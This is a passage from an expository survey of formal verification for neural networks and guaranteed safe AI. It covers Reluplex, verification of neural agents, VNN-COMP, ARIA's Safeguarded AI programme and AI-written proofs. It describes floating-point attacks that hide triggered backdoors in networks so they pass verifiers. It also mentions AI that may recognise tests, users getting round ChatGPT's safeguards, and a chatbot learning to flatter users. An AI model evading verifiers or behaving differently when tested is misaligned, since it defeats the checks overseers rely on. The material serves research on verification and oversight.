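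which is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. Another node adds up the results. A list of 50 clauses has a solution exactly when some input makes the total 50. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no such solver exists.

The proof has a complication, because the inputs of a network are real numbers and need not be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added nodes to force each input close to one of these values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the added nodes did not exclude anything in between. They replaced them with nodes that compute

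ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. (Katz and colleagues also published a repair of their own.)

NP-completeness also requires that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues had proposed checking the violating input itself, but they did not show that it can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive nodes, because fixing the pattern leaves only linear constraints. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit. The general problem is still NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

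The theorem was true, although its first proof was faulty. Nobody's safety depended on that proof, but a similar error in the soundness proof of a verifier could lead to false certificates.

### Temporal formulas for neural agents

Reluplex checks one output at a time, but an aircraft gets a new advisory every second, and each one affects the situation in which the next is issued. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) check what happens over several steps. They model an agent whose actions come from a ReLU network. The environment can respond to each action in several ways, so the future branches as in Rao and Georgeff's trees. Their model includes the network's weights, whereas in model checking of BDI programs the engineer had to assume which reports a network could produce.

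Their simplest example is an agent on a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid with holes in two corners and a goal in a third. The agent picks a direction, but the ice may carry it to either side of that direction instead. If the agent is in the top row with a hole on its right and steps left, it may slip up against the edge or down to the middle square, but it cannot slip into the hole. A policy that always picks a direction with no risk of slipping into a hole satisfies "on every path, avoid the holes for *k* steps" for every *k*. It does not satisfy "on every path, reach the goal at step *k*", because the ice might keep the agent in its starting corner.

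The formulas need the limit *k* because without it, no algorithm can determine, for all such systems, whether *inevitable* F φ is true, even in a deterministic environment. Akintunde and colleagues proved this by storing a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a number. If the tape to the left of the machine's head holds 1, 2 and 1, the number is 0.121. To put a 2 in front, the system adds 2 and divides by ten, which gives 0.2121. To remove the 2, it multiplies by ten and subtracts the whole part. ReLU networks can do this arithmetic, so a neural agent can simulate any Turing machine, and deciding whether the agent eventually reaches a given state would require solving the halting problem.

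The argument requires numbers with unlimited digits, so it does not apply to a real controller, which has finitely many states.

The problem is decidable even over exact real numbers if the number of steps is limited. Akintunde and colleagues translate the agent, its surroundings and the negated formula into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU node records whether the node is active. The program has a solution exactly when some starting state violates the formula. The problem is PSPACE-hard, and the best known method can need to check a program of exponential size in the worst case. A property like "safe on every path after *k* steps" is easier to check, because a single bad path refutes it.

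### Two pilots and a strategic formula

In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), the same four researchers turned to alternating-time temporal logic, which has operators for expressing what a group of agents can bring about. They based their models on interpreted systems, the structures Abadi and Tuttle used for authentication protocols, and added neural networks that the agents use to perceive their surroundings.

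The example uses VerticalCAS, a prototype that advises pilots to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 nodes. Two aircraft each carry a copy, which issues an advisory every second. Each pilot then picks one of two accelerations compatible with the advisory. A configuration counts as safe if the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically.

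At the start, the ownship is descending at 5 feet per second, the intruder is climbing at the same rate, and they will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. In one scenario, the intruder starts about 30 feet below the ownship. If neither pilot accelerated, the aircraft would be at the same altitude after 3 seconds and safely apart again only after 14.

Akintunde and colleagues checked two formulas:

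- The ownship's pilot has a strategy that makes the configuration safe after *k* steps.
- The intruder's pilot has no strategy that prevents the configuration from being safe after *k* steps.

The claim that the ownship can guarantee separation is stronger than the claim that the intruder cannot prevent it. For example, two aircraft at the same height might separate only if one climbs and the other descends. The intruder cannot prevent separation, because whatever its pilot does, the ownship's pilot could do the opposite. But the ownship's pilot cannot guarantee separation if they have to choose without knowing what the intruder's pilot has chosen.

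To refute the first formula, the tool must find a bad reply by the intruder to every choice the ownship's pilot could make. Those choices double the number of future states at each step, so ten steps lead to 1,024 final states. Every transition passes through two networks, each with 315 ReLU nodes. Akintunde and colleagues ran these checks on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which was feasible for short horizons and small sets of starting states.

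This is the closest agent logic has come to a learned controller. Akintunde and colleagues established that their translation gives the right answer for every bounded formula and every system of the kind they model, and they applied it to networks built for a realistic task. Their guarantee is about the translation and uses the truth rules for strategies and time, but no complete set of axioms for them. It covers only safety at step *k* (or up to *k*, depending on the formula), and it assumes that pilots choose among the modelled accelerations and that aircraft move according to the equations. The study did not involve a deployed system.

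Later work has relaxed the time limit. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) presents the first sound algorithm for verifying unbounded properties of agents whose networks have memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extends verification to all of LTL. The undecidability theorem still applies to such general classes of systems, so a sound algorithm must fail to give an answer in some cases.

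### When the arithmetic on the machine differs

The soundness proofs for these verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Working from left to right, a machine that keeps three digits computes 1000 + 1 − 1000 as 0, because it rounds 1001 to 1000, but it computes 1000 − 1000 + 1 as 1. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 digits but behaves the same way with larger numbers.

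Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex's rules are sound, but their implementation used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error at intervals and corrected it when it grew too large, though they acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) exploits this gap to attack MIPVerify. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) had shown that MIPVerify finds the smallest change that fools a network hundreds of times faster than Reluplex. The attack uses a small network in which one node computes *w* − *w* + 1 for some inputs, where *w* is a huge weight. The deployed network adds the 1 last, gets 1, and puts those inputs in a different class from the rest. MIPVerify's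 solver adds the numbers in a different order and gets 0, so MIPVerify misses the second class.

In tests of 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, MIPVerify always reported that the network gave the same answer for all inputs, which was false.

An inspector might notice a weight of 2⁵⁴, or about 18 million billion. But Zombori and colleagues could spread it over 50 layers, with weights averaging only about 2, and the attack still nearly always worked. They also showed how to hide such a network inside an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits. The combined network passes verification just as the original does, but if the top left pixel is slightly bright, it can do whatever the attacker likes. Randomly changing the weights by tiny amounts defeats this particular attack, but the researchers expected others to be found.

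A verifier can avoid rounding errors of its own by always rounding its bounds outwards, but Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this is not enough. Such a verifier could correctly certify that the sum above is always 1 for real numbers, but a chip that adds in the wrong order would still output 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and switch to the wrong class only when those features are present. These networks misled every verifier they tested, because the verifiers' theorems were true of the networks in exact arithmetic but not of the networks as they run on real machines.

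Both attacks need a dishonest designer, so they matter most to an authority that certifies other people's networks. Training tends to produce networks that tolerate small errors, and an honest developer is unlikely to end up with two huge weights that cancel exactly. But verification can also fail on networks built by honest developers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradict the claims of two verifiers. Newer work such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) tries to make the certificate cover the arithmetic that the machine performs.

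### How far verification reaches now

Researchers in neural network verification hold an annual competition, most recently in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, of which α,β-CROWN came first. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

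α,β-CROWN calculates bounds layer by layer on a graphics processor and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose. The two-node network from the Reluplex paper shows why both steps are necessary. If x lies between −1 and 1, each node's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounds allow a total of up to 2, and the proof that it never exceeds 1 fails. After a split at x = 0, one node outputs 0 in each half, and the bound drops to 1.

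The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, but now also much larger ones, such as the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights. As early as 2017, MIPVerify could handle a network with more than 100,000 units, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. But size is a poor measure of difficulty. A typical question about an image classifier concerns tiny changes to one picture, and many nodes stay active or stay inactive under all of those changes. The ACAS Xu property that Reluplex could not resolve covered nearly every encounter at a large vertical separation.

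Ladner and colleagues had to revise the rules because of rounding. In earlier years a counterexample could violate the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be counted as right. A counterexample now has to satisfy the input limits exactly. It can overturn another tool's proof only if the network's output, as computed by one fixed piece of software, also violates the property with no tolerance. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof is penalised only if some tool finds a counterexample.

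Learned controllers are not yet normally required to have verified properties of this kind before they enter service. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, still call formal methods a promising way to make learned robot policies trustworthy enough for deployment. General-purpose language models present a further obstacle, because nobody knows how to define "every request that would help someone commit fraud" as exactly as "between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" defines a region of inputs. The verifiers proposed for guaranteed safe AI face the same obstacle.

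## Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

To prove a general-purpose AI system safe, someone must first define harm and describe the environment where it could occur. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) includes both tasks in a general plan. The 17 people who wrote it include Joseph Halpern, co-author of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

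They call a system *guaranteed safe* if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, ideally after public deliberation about risk
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof, or some other quantitative assurance, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model

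"Safety" here covers any important requirement, not only safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

One proposed example is an AI system for making DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification sets a limit on the risk that a sequence could be used to cause harm. The verifier approves a sequence only if it can show that the risk is below the limit. Since the verifier examines the output, nobody has to understand or trust the AI that proposed the sequence. A shield applies the same idea on a small scale, with its abstraction as the world model and an LTL formula as the specification.

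Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the verdicts of human judges to a formula that captures everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. Strong guarantees require a verifier from the top three of eleven levels. The lowest of these three can at least calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

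### The argument for the proposal

The case for guaranteed safe AI has five premises:

1. Some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear power plants, so their developers should have to meet standards at least as strict.
2. Tests alone cannot show that a system meets such standards.
3. A guarantee about outcomes therefore has to start from a model of how outputs lead to outcomes.
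4. People can build accurate enough models and specifications, with AI's help where necessary.
5. AI can make the proofs affordable.

The first premise is partly a judgement about acceptable risk, but it has precedents in engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

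In support of the second, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that test results apply only to conditions similar to those tested. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely may not stay safe once other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. A capable AI might also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. This shows that testing can miss serious faults, but not that a proof would have caught them, since nobody had a formal definition of the answers ChatGPT should refuse to give.

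The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do this, accurate world models must be possible. But a planner only has to be right about the steps of its own plan and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a guaranteed safe system needs a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification.

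They also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption, but writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true.

### How errors in the model affect the bound

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. Suppose a proof shows that an AI's policy satisfies the specification for *n* steps relative to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

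The formula is easy to extend to a proof that bounds the risk without eliminating it. If the probability of harm within the model is at most *p*, harm can happen in reality in two ways. Either the model is wrong at some step, or it is right throughout and the harm happens anyway. Adding the two bounds gives

probability of harm ≤ *p* + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

In this example, an AI adjusts a power grid once a minute for a day, which is 1,440 steps. A proof shows that the risk of a blackout within the model is at most one in a million, and the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most one in 100,000. The first row of the table gives the resulting bound, and each of the other rows changes one thing.

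| Case | Proved bound | Bound on model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.0001% | 1.4297% | 1.4298% |
| Proof eliminates all risk within the model | 0% | 1.4297% | 1.4297% |
| Model error per step halved | 0.0001% | 0.7174% | 0.7175% |
| AI runs for one hour instead of a day | 0.0001% | 0.0600% | 0.0601% |

In every row, most of the total comes from the model's error, so even a perfect proof would barely change the total. The totals are upper limits rather than forecasts, because they assume that every error in the model causes a blackout.

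No proof within the model can establish ε. Engineers have to estimate it, for example by comparing the model's predictions with the real grid. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, engineers need about 300,000 correct predictions in a row, or 208 days' worth, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 100,000. Getting the model's contribution down to one in a million would require an error rate below one in 1.4 billion, which would take about 8,200 years to confirm in the same way. The guarantee therefore depends on the sort of evidence that is inadequate according to the second premise.

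A cautious model can reduce this dependence by allowing for a range of behaviour, so that it is wrong less often. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, with a proof that has to hold for everything people might do. But a model that allows for too much may leave no provably safe action, as with the water tank and the blocked pipe. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose shorter deployments and a monitor that hands control to a backup system when observations contradict the model. If the monitor caught 99% of the grid model's errors in time, their contribution would fall to about 0.014%, still more than 100 times the proved bound.

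### Checking proofs instead of deciding formulas

In this proposal, unlike in most of the systems described so far, an AI searches for a proof and a small program checks it. The checker reads the proof line by line and confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. It could check the three-step proof about the clear, dry corridor this way without being able to find it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it even when the proofs are far too long to read. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) remarks that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

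This arrangement is safe only if the checker is sound. If its rules allowed a false conclusion, or a programming error let an invalid step through, the gate could approve a dangerous output. Honest mathematicians might never come across such a flaw, but an AI trained to get proofs accepted could well find it.

Incompleteness and undecidability only affect whether the AI finds a proof before the operator's deadline. As with Agent-C, they can at worst cause the gate to block safe outputs. Something still has to control the power grid while outputs are blocked, which is another reason for a backup system.

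The logics K and LTL and the language Cedar, by contrast, are restricted enough for a program to answer questions without anyone supplying a proof. The two approaches compare as follows:

| | Decision procedure | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a formula | a formula and a proposed proof |
| Language | must be decidable | can be undecidable |
| Meaning of "yes" | the formula is valid | the formula is valid |
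| Meaning of "no" | the formula is not valid | this proof fails, but another may succeed |

Checking a proof is decidable even in an undecidable logic, because a proof is a finite list of steps and the checker only has to test each one. A specification language can therefore include probabilities, physics and statements about all possible programs, but a failed check then no longer guarantees that there is a counterexample.

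Steve Omohundro, who helped write the 2024 proposal, nevertheless argues in an online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that if a system is actually safe, Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof that it is. But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every model of the axioms, and the statement that a system is safe can be true without being true in every model.

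A robot could be programmed to stand still while it works through all the consequences of the axioms of arithmetic, and to drive into the corridor if it ever derives 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the robot never moves. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the robot never moves. This is compatible with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which the axioms prove every statement that is true in all their models. Some of their models contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and in some of these the robot moves at a step that no real robot would ever reach.

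Nobody needs to build such a robot. Omohundro himself says, when discussing the halting problem, that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs because they can design systems to be verifiable. This argument is better than the one from completeness, but it relies on good design, which no theorem about a logic guarantees.

### Modelling bridges, cells and aircraft

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain faults in the program but did not prove that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

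He considers biology even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms. They chose a "minimal" cell because a human one would have been too complex. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need detailed data about its initial state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also says that predicting the effects of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

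Omohundro replies that engineers already build safely from models whose limits they know. The world has about five million bridges, and collapses are rare. A proof assistant could check that an AI's bridge design follows the engineers' rules, and anyone could recheck the proof without trusting the AI.

He adds that a proof doesn't have to simulate a system moment by moment. His example is a weight on a spring. Its total energy, ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², stays constant, where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point. If the energy is 2 joules and the stiffness is 4 newtons per metre, ½ × 4 × *x*² cannot exceed 2, so the weight never moves more than 1 metre from its resting point as long as nothing pushes it. A critic in the same discussion doubted that systems as complex as large neural networks have such regularities. Omohundro agreed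 that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but said that people could still impose constraints on these systems and prove that they stay within them.

Another critic pointed out that the rules for bridges work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone could deliberately design a bridge that followed all the rules and still collapsed. This is a serious problem for a proposal meant to work with untrusted AI designers. Omohundro conceded that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He argued that this makes proofs covering every possible attack more necessary, but such proofs need a model that includes every possible attack.

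Dickson also wrote that no physically deployed system has the kind of guarantee the proposal describes. A participant in the discussion cited ACAS X in reply, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin published a formal verification of ACAS X in 2015, and the Federal Aviation Administration has since deployed the system. Another participant noted that the proof covered only part of the problem and assumed that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. ACAS X is a partial counterexample because it shows that engineers can prove useful properties of a deployed system relative to a simplified model, although its advice comes from a computed table rather than a trained network.

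The two sides also disagree about how much certainty the proposal requires. Dickson takes it to promise failure rates of effectively zero. A defender correctly replied that it accepts proved limits on the probability of failure. Dickson answered that a limit of 1% would help little against an adversary who looks for the exceptions. The grid example supports his concern, because its total of 1.43% a day would be unacceptable even without an adversary.

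### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, somebody would still have to specify which outcomes are harmful. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, and the developer cannot know where a user will post the chatbot's answer.

A programmer in the discussion raised a similar problem about software. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a proof that the program never damages any other system on the internet would need to include the code of every server it might contact, because an ordinary-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server.

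Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They write that people disagree about what counts as harm, and that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to identify its beliefs. Measurable substitutes for harm tend to fail once a system optimises for them. For example, a chatbot that has to minimise complaints might learn to flatter its users.

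They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them differ. The first point is fair, but an approach that offers a guarantee depends more on that statement being right. The second is plausible, but language models often make errors when writing Cedar policies, which suggests that people would have to check an AI's proposals closely.

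Omohundro's main reply is to choose simpler specifications. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had approved it. "Signed" has an exact definition, so the proof would be about cryptography and hardware instead of human bodies. This seems achievable and useful, but the authority would still have to judge whether each sequence is dangerous, and it could approve a dangerous one by mistake. The 2024 proposal does describe what Dickson criticised, an AI that verifies whether a given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a limit.

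His last objection is that a buyer may have a valid proof about a synthesiser but no way to tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. The same problem arises with a chatbot on a remote server. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases the cryptographic keys the machine needs to operate if it detects tampering. That would protect a genuine machine after manufacture, but the buyer would still need evidence that it was genuine to begin with.

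### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government. The programme had £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, its first director, told ARIA (2024) that it aimed to show that AI could improve critical infrastructure with "the same kind of safety assurances" as nuclear power and passenger aviation. Electricity was an obvious candidate because balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

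The original plan had three strands. One would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and another would develop AI systems that could use those tools. The third would test a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI's outputs against the specification before they take effect. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* states that the third strand should demonstrate better performance and reliability than current operations in safety-critical fields. Such a demonstration would have directly tested whether a proof-based gatekeeper can constrain a deployed learned system.

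ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning strand. ARIA's *Funded projects* records that it first offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to develop full proposals, and later cancelled the strand. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

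Dalrymple then became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* update. Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0* in May 2026. The £18 million now goes towards the tools. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

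The revised plan still includes AI controllers, with monitors and backups, for systems such as energy grids, but it also covers verified software and hardware with no learned component. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Such a firewall could stop an attack by an AI agent without any proof about the agent itself.

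Ammann also lists as unsolved the identity problem that Dickson raised, of how an outsider can tell that a proof is about the system in question and not some other one. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. One strand of the programme therefore studies how people can inspect them, for instance by having software point out unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

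Her document reports no completed demonstration. It states that the programme should produce convincing examples before it ends in late 2027. Some of the money for applications was still unallocated in May. The practical success it cites comes from HACMS, an earlier American military programme. Formally verified components, including the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of which was a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software can be secure, but the components were conventional programs.

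### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Dalrymple correctly expected that general AI models would learn to write proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that the company's model Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

In October, Anthropic reported a project closer to the aims of guaranteed safe AI. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, it used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Compiled code is what a processor runs, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated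 inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026).

One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, not just on the generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases it had to fix the code before it could prove anything. For comparison, experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4.

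This is strong evidence for the fifth premise, that AI can make proofs practical to produce. It also counts against part of Dickson's critique, in which he predicted that major help from AI would come only with superintelligence, if at all. However, he had already accepted that AI would probably help with theorem proving, and his doubts were mainly about modelling and specification.

The project advances the verifier but does little for the other two components, the world model and the safety specification. It needed both, but only in their easiest forms. The "world" was a processor, whose manufacturer defines exactly what each instruction does, and the specification was a standard condition such as the absence of memory errors. The project did not have to model people, weather or disease, or define harm. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification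 company, write that the bottleneck in ordinary software also moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions as proofs become easier to produce.

The proofs also concern the libraries, not Claude. Claude was the untrusted prover, so the checker had to be sound, but no one had to show that Claude was safe. Suppose an AI agent that controls a power grid uses one of the libraries to read sensor data. The proof can rule out a crash caused by a malformed message, but the agent can still read a valid message correctly and then cut off a hospital's power.
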